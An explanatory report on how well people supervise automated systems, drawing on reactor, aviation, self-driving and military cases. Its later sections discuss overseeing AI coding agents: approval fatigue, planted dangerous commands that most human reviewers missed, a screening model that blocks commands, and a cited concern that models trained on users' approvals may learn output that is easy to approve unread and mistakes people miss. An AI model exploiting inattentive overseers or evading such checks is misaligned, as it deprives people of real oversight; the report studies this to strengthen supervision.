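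The instruments misled the crew. Airbus had programmed the computer to ignore the wing's angle to the oncoming air when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the angle reading is unreliable at such low speeds. The stalled plane was moving forward so slowly that the stall warning stopped. When the co-pilot briefly lowered the nose, which was the right action, the measured speed rose and the warning started again, so he seemed to be making things worse. The pilots also had no gauge showing the wing's angle to the air.

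But the stall warning was correct and continuous for most of the first minute of the stall, before this problem appeared. Other Airbus crews had lost their speed readings in much the same way and kept control of their planes. The BEA found that the co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. It also thought that surprise had broken down their teamwork within the first minute. As in THERP's curve, the crew had almost no time for diagnosis, although an experienced pilot could have kept the plane safe without diagnosing the problem.

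### The 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX a program called MCAS, which could move the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down if it calculated that the plane was climbing too steeply. The original version relied on a single sensor and could act again a few seconds after the pilot corrected it.

Boeing's safety assessment assumed that if MCAS acted by mistake, pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. They could press a thumb switch to move the stabilizer back, then cut power to the stabilizer's motor with two cutout switches, which were in effect a kill switch for MCAS. In 2020, staff of the US House transportation committee reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the outcome catastrophic.

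Three crews met the fault in airline service:

| Flight | Use of the cutout switches | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air 043, October 28, 2018 | After repeated nose-down movements | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610, October 29, 2018 | Never | Crashed, 189 dead |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 10, 2019 | About 35 seconds after MCAS first acted | Crashed, 157 dead |

The first two flights used the same aircraft, with the same faulty sensor. Indonesia's transport safety committee published its final report on them in October 2019. On the first flight, a third pilot was riding in the cockpit. The captain didn't know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual, but he realised the stabilizer was moving when it shouldn't and switched off its power. When he switched the power back on, the problem returned, so he switched it off again and flew by hand to Jakarta. His written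 report of the fault did not mention that he had switched off the stabilizer's power.

From take-off, the next morning's crew had a shaking control column, a false stall warning, and conflicting speed and altitude readings. The captain countered MCAS more than twenty times while the first officer searched the handbook for a procedure. The captain then handed the controls to the first officer, who made smaller corrections, and the plane dived into the sea less than 12 minutes after take-off.

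The Ethiopian crew had an advantage over both, because Boeing had told airlines after the first crash to use the cutout switches for this fault. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, MCAS acted at 8:40:00 a.m. local time and again about 20 seconds later. At 8:40:35 the first officer called for the cutout, and the captain agreed. But the stabilizer was already pushing the nose well down, and the engines were still at take-off power. The plane was going so fast that the pilots could not turn the hand wheel that moves the stabilizer when the motor is off. More than two and a half minutes after that call, they apparently restored power to the motor to try the thumb switch. MCAS acted once more, and the plane hit the ground within half a minute.

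The pilots diagnosed their fault much faster than most crews in the simulator studies did, but still too late. The switch removed the cause but left the plane in the dangerous position it was already in. To use the switch safely, the pilots first had to bring the stabilizer back with the thumb switch and keep their speed down, while several false warnings distracted them.

### Poor skill or poor displays?

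Investigators often have to decide whether a crew lacked skill or whether almost anyone would have failed with the same instruments. Comparing crews that faced the same fault is one of the few ways to tell.

At Halden, the display was the only planned difference between the two groups, so it was clearly to blame. At Three Mile Island, the evidence points to both the display and the company's operator training, because a separate crew at Davis-Besse had misread the same signs in the same way. A more skilful operator who had learned the same rule about the pressurizer might have cut the flow even sooner.

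Skill mattered more on Air France 447, since other crews coped with the same loss of speed readings. The erratic stall warning better explains why the crew failed to recover than why the aircraft stalled.

The 737 MAX doesn't fit either description very well. The pilots could all work the switches, but the Lion Air crews lacked information about their aircraft that Boeing had chosen not to give them. One success in three flights is also too little evidence to estimate how often ordinary crews would have coped, particularly as the successful crew had an extra pilot.

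SPAR-H gives a rough idea of how much each remedy might be worth. The figures below are chances of a failed diagnosis under high stress, with the method's correction where it applies:

| Time | Display | Training | Failed diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barely enough | Normal | Normal | 0.20 |
| Barely enough | Normal | Poor | 0.67 |
| Barely enough | Misleading | Normal | 0.91 |
| Barely enough | Misleading | Good | 0.83 |
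| Extra | Normal | Normal | 0.002 |
| Extra | Misleading | Normal | 0.10 |

Poor training does a lot of harm, but good training offsets very little of the harm from a misleading display. Correcting the display cuts the failure rate from 0.91 to 0.20. Both rates are products of multipliers set by judgment, so their exact values are not very reliable, though the Halden result with the relief valve suggests that the display multiplier is not exaggerated.

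### Agents that work faster than people read

A reactor crew has alarms and, by design, half an hour to respond, but a person watching an AI agent may have neither. Suppose an agent writes 3,000 words of log a minute. Most people read about 240 words a minute, so they would need twelve and a half hours to read the log from one hour of the agent's work, and 100 hours to read the log from an eight-hour overnight run. The overseer would have to skim or read only what another program selects.

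A company that tests its overseers with planted commands could also time how long they take to notice one and decide to stop the agent. The formula from the reactor simulators would then show how much time the agent must leave them to respond. For 99 percent of overseers to respond in time, they need *t*½ × e^(2.33σ) minutes, where *t*½ is the median response time. With a median of two minutes and a σ of 0.7, about what the researchers measured for simple alarm responses at boiling-water reactors, they need roughly ten minutes.

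An agent that deletes one file a second would delete 600 in ten minutes. If the company could tolerate losing only 20 in that time, it would have to limit the agent to two deletions a minute. Few companies would accept such a low limit on everything an agent does, but many could accept it for deletions and payments while letting the agent read and draft at full speed.

The result could easily be too optimistic. Reactor crews train for particular alarms and work in teams, whereas an agent that misunderstands an instruction may set off no alarm, in which case nobody starts diagnosing the problem. Designers who assume that a person will step in within a few seconds are repeating Boeing's assumption, with less evidence about their users than Boeing had about pilots.

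Requiring human approval before each risky command removes the deadline. In SPAR-H, going from barely enough time to extra time makes a diagnosis error a hundred times less likely. An automatic pause also largely removes the deadline when an agent is already running. But like the Ethiopian crew's switches, stopping the agent doesn't reverse what has already happened. The overseer also needs a way to undo the last few minutes of the agent's work, and needs to know whether to do that before or after cutting the agent off.

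Extra time helps the overseer much less if the agent reports "backup complete" when it has only sent the backup command. Similarly, the relief-valve light at Three Mile Island showed only that the valve had been commanded to close. A separate check that the backup exists and opens would help more than another hour to think.

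## Whether supervisors stay alert when the system rarely fails

The crews at Three Mile Island and on Air France 447 misread what was happening, but they knew that something was wrong. Someone who supervises a dependable automatic system may not even notice that it has failed. After months without a fault, a supervisor has little reason to keep checking and may be looking elsewhere when the system fails.

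### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The classic account of this problem is a five-page paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about process plants, where computers were taking over from people who had controlled the equipment by hand. Her argument runs as follows:

1. Designers see operators as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can.
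2. They can't automate everything. The operator has to watch the computer and take over when it fails, which means handling the rare and difficult cases.
3. Taking over requires practised control. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting smoothly, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. An experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may control the plant like a beginner.
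4. It also requires knowledge of how the plant behaves, which people acquire by controlling it and seeing the results, and of what it is doing now. Operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for this. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no time to do so.

Automation therefore deprives operators of the practice they need for the work that remains. That work requires more skill than before, because operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong.

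Monitoring an automatic system is difficult too. If a company installed a computer because it makes better and faster decisions than people, nobody can check those decisions as they happen. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large. Bainbridge saw problems with the obvious remedies. Operators who have to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm helps, but someone has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making the computer fail more often would keep operators alert, but they would stop trusting it.

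Bainbridge recommended an automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap. A person could respond instead if the process can safely wait several minutes. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response whatever it cost. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. She also thought the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice at work.

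Her paper bases its argument on other people's studies rather than on an experiment. One of its few first-hand examples is an automated plant where managers had to be present at night to keep the operators from switching it to manual. Those operators apparently wanted to do more of the work themselves, which suggests that laziness is a poor explanation for the problem.

### Watching for something rare

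Experiments on sustained watching began after Britain's air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth in 1943 to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines, according to the review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. Mackworth built a plain clock face with a single pointer that moved one step a second. Twelve times every half-hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped two steps, and the volunteer had to press a key each time.

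Volunteers missed about 16 percent of the double jumps in the first half-hour, 26 percent in the second and 28 percent in the fourth. Other laboratories later found similar declines. *The vigilance decrement*, another review, reports that reactions also slow during a long watch. Short breaks helped, and in one of Mackworth's experiments a telephone call partway through brought performance back up. The volunteers' attention had lapsed, but they could still do the task.

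Bainbridge cited Mackworth when she wrote that nobody can watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Mackworth's volunteers did better than that, still catching nearly three-quarters of the pointer jumps they were watching for after two hours. But they had 24 jumps an hour to hold their attention, while a supervisor may wait a year for a real failure.

Rare targets are easier to miss, even when people haven't been watching for long. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner tested this in 2005 with a search task similar to screening luggage. People missed the target 7 percent of the time when it appeared in half the images, but 30 percent of the time when it appeared in only one in a hundred, largely because they gave up searching sooner.

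### Leaving it to the machine

In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested volunteers who, unlike Mackworth's, had automatic help. The volunteers did two tasks by hand in a simulated cockpit while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults, though it sometimes failed to correct one. They noticed about a third of these failures when the system's reliability was constant, and about 82 percent when it alternated between more and less reliable periods. When volunteers had only the gauges to watch, they caught nearly all the failures in both conditions. The high miss rate therefore depended on having other work to do, as most supervisors do.

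Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) tested what people do when an automated aid gives no warning. Students steered and watched gauges in a simple flight simulation. Half had a computer aid that warned them of problems and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

In six events, a gauge showed a problem but the aid gave no warning. Students without the aid responded to 97 percent of these events, but students with it responded to only 59 percent. In six other events, the aid recommended something the gauges showed to be wrong, and students followed it about 65 percent of the time. Both kinds of error are examples of automation bias.

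The aid could still have been worth having. Students without it missed 3 percent of the six events. If an aid catches 99 percent of problems and the person misses 41 percent of the rest, together they miss only about 0.4 percent. On these figures, a person with the aid does better than one without it as long as the aid catches more than about 93 percent of problems. But a designer who assumed that people stay as alert with the aid as without it would expect a miss rate of 0.03 percent, when the actual rate would be almost 14 times as high.

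The participants were students with nothing at stake, so these percentages don't transfer directly to a control room. The experiment is still good evidence that an aid can make people worse at catching problems it fails to flag, because the two groups faced the same events.

Automation bias is one of four problems that people often lump together:

| Problem | What goes wrong | How to recognise it |
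|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The person accepts the machine's output, or its silence, in place of other evidence | Their mistakes match the machine's mistakes |
| Complacency | The person rarely checks the machine because it has been working | Checks become less frequent as the good record gets longer |
| Fatigue | The person is tired | They do other tasks worse too, and rest helps |
| Loss of skill | The person can no longer judge or do the work well | They do it badly even when rested, attentive and working without the machine |

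The clearest recent measurement of lost skill comes from medicine. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI arrived, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of examinations. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4 percent in examinations they did without AI. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use the AI, so other changes, such as in the number of patients, may have contributed to the drop.

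### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A computer was driving, and a trained operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. This account follows the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

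The car was a Volvo with factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber had set both to switch off whenever its own computer was driving, because Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and the brakes were not able to prioritize one system's commands over the other's when they conflicted.

Uber's software could also brake, but its engineers worried about false alarms. If avoiding a collision would take very hard braking, the software waited one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but it did not alert the operator during that second. If its strongest permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, without trying to soften the impact.

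Counting down to the impact, the main events were:

- 5.6 seconds: The radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle.
- 5.2 to 1.5 seconds: The classification switches repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. With each change the software discards her earlier positions, so it doesn't work out that she is crossing. Its designers had not allowed for people who cross outside a crosswalk.
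- 1.2 seconds: The software recognises the emergency and begins its one-second wait.
- About 1 second: The operator looks up.
- 0.2 seconds: The alert sounds.
- 0.02 seconds: The operator starts to steer away. The car is travelling at 39 miles per hour.

The operator's phone was streaming a television show. She looked down toward it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds straight. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could have avoided the crash.

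Uber put two people in each car until the autumn of 2017. It then gave the second person's note-taking to the operator, who could do it on a tablet, and used the spare staff to run more cars. Each car had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. In the few checks they made between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the company's phone rule. Uber fired nine and retrained the other nine.

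Volvo later simulated the crash with its own emergency braking switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 versions and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly. But British researchers who recreated the crash with a dummy also found the standard Volvo either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

The NTSB ruled out fatigue and attributed the operator's distraction to complacency. Mackworth's half-hour decline in vigilance doesn't explain it either, because the operator's longest look away came only about a quarter of an hour after she reached public roads. Watching a television show is a deliberate act, so her behaviour could reasonably be called misconduct as well as complacency. She had completed the route 73 times with the computer driving, and that experience may have convinced her that it was safe to look away.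 We can't tell from one case how much each contributed.

Uber's mistake was to rely on one driver, whom it rarely checked, after turning off Volvo's automatic braking and removing the second operator. A layer of protection analysis would not have counted the driver as a safeguard, because she got no alarm until 0.2 seconds before impact. When Uber resumed testing that December, it left Volvo's braking on, removed the one-second wait and put a second operator back in the car. It also installed a camera system that alerts drivers who look away for several seconds.

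### Approving an AI agent's commands

Companies that make coding agents have far more data on how people supervise. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of these requests, and describes "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the acceptance rate at 97 percent.

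The approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. If 97 percent of the commands are fine, a perfect reviewer will also approve 97 percent. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents, so they seem willing to object when they have something substantial to read. But people often reject a plan because they want something different, not because it is dangerous.

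Measuring supervisors' attention requires knowing which commands are harmful. Anthropic had an outside firm hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Auto mode, in which another AI model screens the coding agent's commands, blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

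Testers caught about 17 percent of the planted commands that came early in a session and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more requests. This drop resembles the decline Mackworth found, but fading attention can't explain most of the failures, because testers missed about 83 percent of the early commands. They may not have read the requests, or may not have recognised the danger. Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

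The testers would also have added very little as a second layer. They caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. If their mistakes had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about 16. Putting a tester behind auto mode would have cut the share of missed commands only from 11.0 to 10.4 percent.

The study is limited because Anthropic was testing a feature it wanted customers to adopt. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they may have read requests less carefully than someone whose own database was at risk. But many real users had already reduced the number of requests they saw. In June 2026, about 48 percent of active command-line users had a rule that let almost any command run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks bypassed.

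In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. Claude Code now goes back to asking the user for approval if the screening model blocks three commands in a row or twenty in a session. This closely resembles the arrangement Bainbridge described, because the machine handles the routine decisions and the person gets the difficult ones with less recent practice. Testers caught few of the planted commands, so the change probably makes most users safer. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. An earlier version of the screening model missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped.

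### Whether overseeing wears down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer." They argue that users must both get the work done and check the agent, which produces more than anyone can read. Users respond by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests. As they do less of the work themselves, they also lose the knowledge needed to spot mistakes.

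Training could make AI models harder to supervise, a possibility Bainbridge didn't have to consider. AI companies often train and evaluate their models on users' reactions. If a tired user approves anything with a confident summary, those approvals count in favor of confident summaries. If the company trains on them, the next model may produce output that is even easier to approve without reading. It might also learn which mistakes people tend to miss.

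This position paper doesn't follow any overseers over time. Its evidence comes largely from older automation, studies of people who use chatbots, and programmers' own accounts of losing concentration. The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a risk, not something they observed. Their slogan also combines two effects. Approving hundreds of requests may dull someone's attention within an afternoon, while skill fades over months because the person has stopped doing the work. A company could reduce the loss of attention by asking for fewer approvals, and its staff could still lose their skills.

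One objection they discuss is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise in the middle of a long plan. They also think that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up.

### Better-aimed interruption

Some evidence suggests that users adapt. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people use Claude Code, which The Greek Courier reprinted as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). New users let the agent run without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for users with around 750 sessions of experience. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users, Blockchain News reports.

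On an optimistic reading, experienced users no longer approve each step but watch the overall direction and step in when something looks wrong. That would be a sensible use of limited attention. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers, or under 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They were happier looking for the kinds of mistake the AI tended to make, or concentrating on borderline cases, but the researchers did not report that this caught more errors.

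The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical about the Claude Code figures and says experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The intervention rate nearly doubled, but rose by only four percentage points. There are also more mundane explanations for the rise. Users who have turned off approvals can't refuse a request, so they can only object by interrupting. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, on which it goes wrong more often. People who found the agent unmanageable may have quit long before 750 sessions. The default settings matter too, since every new user started with approvals on and had to learn how to turn them off.

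The published figures count interruptions but don't show what the interruptions prevented. To find out whether experienced users aim better, a company would need to know how often they stop harmful steps and how often they stop harmless ones. Psychologists who study vigilance combine the two rates into a measure called d′ (d-prime):

d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*H* is the share of harmful steps that the person stops, *F* is the share of harmless steps that they stop, and z converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve. A d′ of zero means that the person can't tell the two apart. In the invented examples below, the new user stops 5 percent of harmless steps and the experienced users stop 9 percent, roughly matching the interruption rates in Anthropic's study:

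| User | Harmless steps stopped | Harmful steps stopped | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| New user | 5% | 20% | 0.8 |
| Experienced, aims better | 9% | 50% | 1.3 |
| Experienced, only interrupts more | 9% | 29% | 0.8 |
| Experienced, interrupts at random | 9% | 9% | 0 |

The third user stops more harmful steps than the new user but is no better at recognising them. All three experienced users would have nearly the same number of interruptions.

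A company could collect this data by planting fake dangerous steps, as Anthropic did, and following the same users from their first weeks to their 750th session. It should also record whether each interruption came before the damage, because a user can correctly identify a harmful deletion but too late to stop it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest other warning signs, such as reviews getting shorter while approvals stay constant, or taking no longer when the agent's work becomes more complicated. They acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start trying to score well instead of reviewing carefully. A reviewer who learns to recognise planted commands could score well and still miss the real ones.

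The company could test separately for loss of skill by periodically asking overseers to do some of the work without the agent and comparing their results with those of colleagues who still do it regularly. If the overseers' d′ falls while their unaided work stays good, the problem is probably attention, and fewer, better-chosen approvals might help. If both fall, changing how often the agent asks for approval won't be enough.

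## What training changes and what it does not

Companies usually respond to inattentive or out-of-practice operators by training them. Training works best for tasks that engineers can describe in advance and operators can rehearse. It does much less to keep people suspicious of a machine that is nearly always right.

### The nuclear industry after Three Mile Island

The crew at Three Mile Island had practised on a simulator in Virginia that belonged to the company that made their reactor. Its control panel differed from theirs, and nobody had programmed it to reproduce an accident like the one they faced. The Kemeny commission thought their training might have been adequate for normal running, but that it paid too little attention to serious accidents. Over the next decade or so, the American industry and its regulator changed how operators trained:

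- Simulators. From 1987 the NRC's licensing rules pushed companies to test operators on a simulator that copied their own plant's control room, and by the early 1990s nearly every site had one.
- Procedures. The old emergency procedures covered one type of accident each, so a crew had to diagnose the accident before it could pick the right one. The new ones start from symptoms.
- Accreditation. In December 1979 the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and reviews their training programmes. A plant has to renew its accreditation every few years.
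- Requalification. Operators train continuously, on a cycle of no more than two years, and take an operating test every year.

The change in procedures probably mattered most for a crew in the Three Mile Island operators' position. In Westinghouse's version, operators repeatedly check six safety functions in order of priority, starting with whether the chain reaction has stopped and whether the core is being cooled. If one is in danger, they follow steps to restore it, even if they don't yet know what has broken. They may cut back emergency cooling only when several readings all show that the reactor has enough water. A crew following that rule in 1979 would have had to leave the pumps running.

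The NRC counted 2.38 significant events per reactor at American plants in 1985 and 0.10 in 1997, and no American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island. But the hardware changed too. The NRC required a direct indication of whether a relief valve was open, an instrument showing how close the reactor's water was to boiling, and a display that gathered the most important readings in one place. Companies also replaced unreliable equipment and started telling each other about their mistakes. With so many changes at once, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from training. The count also starts six years after the accident, so it doesn't show the effect of the earliest reforms.

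Symptom-based procedures also have limits. The crews in the Halden simulator study used them, and half still failed when the usual radiation readings were missing. Control-room training also does not help with problems that do not show up in the control room. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. Inspectors and managers had missed the signs for years.

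### Teamwork training in cockpits and operating theatres

Crew resource management teaches crews to share information, divide the work and challenge a captain who is making a mistake. United Airlines started one of the first programmes in 1981, three years after one of its DC-8s ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon. The captain was dealing with a landing-gear problem, and his crew failed to make him see how little fuel was left.

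In 2001, Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 published accounts of the training and found that people generally liked it, learned from it and behaved differently in simulators afterwards. Its effect on accidents was unclear. In 2008, Paul O'Connor and colleagues combined 16 evaluations and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge, but too little evidence to judge the effect on accidents.

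Airline accidents are so rare that it is hard to show whether training prevents them. If untrained crews had one serious accident per million flights and training prevented a quarter of them, researchers would need about 440 million flights, split evenly between trained and untrained crews, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. They would expect about 220 accidents among the untrained crews and 165 among the trained ones. That many flights is more than ten years of the world's airline traffic. The lack of proof is therefore only weak evidence that the training doesn't work, but it also means that airlines adopted the training largely because of simulator scores and its plausibility.

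Patients die in surgery much more often than planes crash, so hospitals offer a better test of whether training prevents deaths. In 2010, Julia Neily and colleagues reported on a similar programme at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. Annual surgical deaths fell by 18 percent at the 74 hospitals whose teams had taken the training and by 7 percent at 34 that had not yet taken it. The study did not assign hospitals at random, and the programme introduced briefings and checklists as well as teaching. The study is still one of the few large ones to connect teamwork training to deaths.

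### Telling people about failures and letting them meet one

Crew resource management helps people challenge a colleague, but getting them to challenge a machine seems harder. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments and concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it.

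The evidence that teaching people about automation bias reduces it is mixed. In 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that such teaching made students less likely to follow wrong advice from a computer aid, but didn't help them notice problems when the aid gave no warning. In 2001, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues tried similar teaching with professional airline pilots, along with on-screen prompts to verify the automation's output, and found no effect from either.

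A group in Berlin instead let some trainees see an automated aid fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The aid raised the alarm when something broke, named the fault and proposed a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to check it. During training, the aid missed two of the ten faults for half of the students and worked perfectly for the others. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly before its first failure.

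| In the test | Warned only | Warned, and saw the aid miss faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to notice the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to notice the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The warning alone did very little. After a single real failure, the first group had learned nearly everything that the second group had learned in training. But seeing the aid miss faults didn't protect anyone against accepting a wrong diagnosis, and a fifth of those who accepted it had looked at all the readings they needed to prove it wrong.

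Manzey, Bahner and Hüper had already run the reverse experiment, in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training. As Bahner and colleagues describe it, those trainees later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than trainees who had only been warned, but checked no more than the others when the aid reported nothing wrong. People apparently learn to distrust the particular function they have seen fail. A trainer who wants them to catch both wrong diagnoses and missed faults therefore has to include both kinds of failure in training.

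Experiments like these, with about a dozen people in each group, can easily miss a moderate effect. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested 88 students on a similar task. Half of them saw the aid give one wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 4.5 percent of those students followed it, compared with 20.4 percent of the rest. Of the 11 students who made the mistake, six hadn't checked everything. The other five had, but four of them seem not to have taken in what they were looking at. A rule requiring specific checks before approval wouldn't have helped those four, who had already made the checks.

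The students in that experiment took the test within about two hours of seeing the failure, while a real overseer might not face one until months after training. When other researchers left a week between training and testing, the differences in trust that the training had produced disappeared during the three-hour test. People who had trained with an aid that missed faults were also very likely to accept a wrong diagnosis, much as in Berlin.

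### How quickly skills fade

In 1998, Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined 53 studies of skill loss. After more than a year without practice, average performance had fallen by about 1.4 standard deviations. A drop that size would put a typical trainee at roughly the level of the bottom 8 percent when the course ended. People lost skill at mental tasks faster than at physical ones.

Airline pilots show a similar pattern. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off much of the automation. Their hand-flying was a little rusty but mostly sound. They had much more trouble tracking the plane's position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. People who oversee automation mainly need this ability to keep track of a system and notice when something has failed.

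Practice has to be frequent to hold some emergency skills. In a trial published in 2019, Robert Anderson and colleagues randomly assigned hospital staff to practise resuscitation on a mannequin at different intervals. After a year, the share who could do it to an excellent standard was:

| Practice interval | Excellent performance |
|---|---|
| Every month | 58% |
| Every 3 months | 26% |
| Every 6 months | 21% |
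| Every 12 months | 15% |

Many employers require a resuscitation course only every two years. No single interval suits every task, but the cost of a long one is easy to estimate in the same way as for a shutdown valve that a plant tests on a schedule. If people fall below standard at a rate λ and a refresher every *T* months restores all of them, the average share below standard is

1 − (1 − e^(−λ*T*)) / (λ*T*)

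For short intervals this is about λ*T*/2, the same as for the valve. Suppose 5 percent of qualified overseers fall below standard each month. At any given time, about 25 percent are below standard with yearly refreshers, 7 percent with quarterly ones, and 2.5 percent with monthly ones. For the same number of training hours, short, frequent sessions may therefore work better than one long annual course. The formula covers only forgetting, so it leaves out people who still have the skill but are tired or distracted.

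### The Patriot missile crews of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode a person has to authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless a person stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units fired on nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led a study of what had gone wrong with the crews. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) gives the fullest account.

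In the first incident, the system misclassified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the crew let the system fire. Commanders then put the launchers on standby so that someone would have to check again before any launch. In the second incident, electronic interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battle ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. But the units were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired, and its interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18.

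The standby order worked as a makeshift interlock, and the officer removed it without realising or remembering what would follow. Hawley thinks the crews in both incidents did what the Army had taught them. Their training consisted largely of drills in fixed routines, and units counted a crew as ready for combat once it could perform them. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) adds that tests had repeatedly shown the software misidentifying aircraft, but the people who trained the crews never learned of this. Patriot units learned to react quickly and trust the system without question. An Army board of inquiry called the weapon "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

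After concentrating on ballistic missiles for 12 years, Patriot officers had also lost some of their ability to track everything else in the sky, according to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). After the 1991 Gulf War, when the Army considered Patriot a great success, it shortened crews' training and gave the jobs to less experienced people. Hawley argues, much as Bainbridge did, that automation usually increases the need for training.

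Better training alone would probably not have been enough. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, agreed that operators had learned to trust the software too much. But it also found that the radio system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly and that Patriot batteries had weak data links to the rest of the air defences, so a sceptical crew would have had few other sources to check. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, and Patriot wrongly engaged one aircraft in roughly 20,000 flights. Because there were so few real targets, these errors made up 18 percent of all engagements. Crews who judged the system by how rarely it made such errors would have had good reason to trust it.

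After the two incidents, the Army added similar scenarios to its training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. By Hawley's account, it didn't make the courses much longer, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory followed one unit as it learned to use new software in 2005 and 2006, and found that the unit completed its training events without reaching its performance goals. In its review for 2013, the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, still called Patriot training inadequate for complex engagements. Crews in operational tests went on making similar mistakes when events departed from the script, so the added scenarios seem to have prepared them mainly for repeats of the earlier incidents.

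### Doctors who had taken a course on AI

The closest recent evidence on AI comes from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

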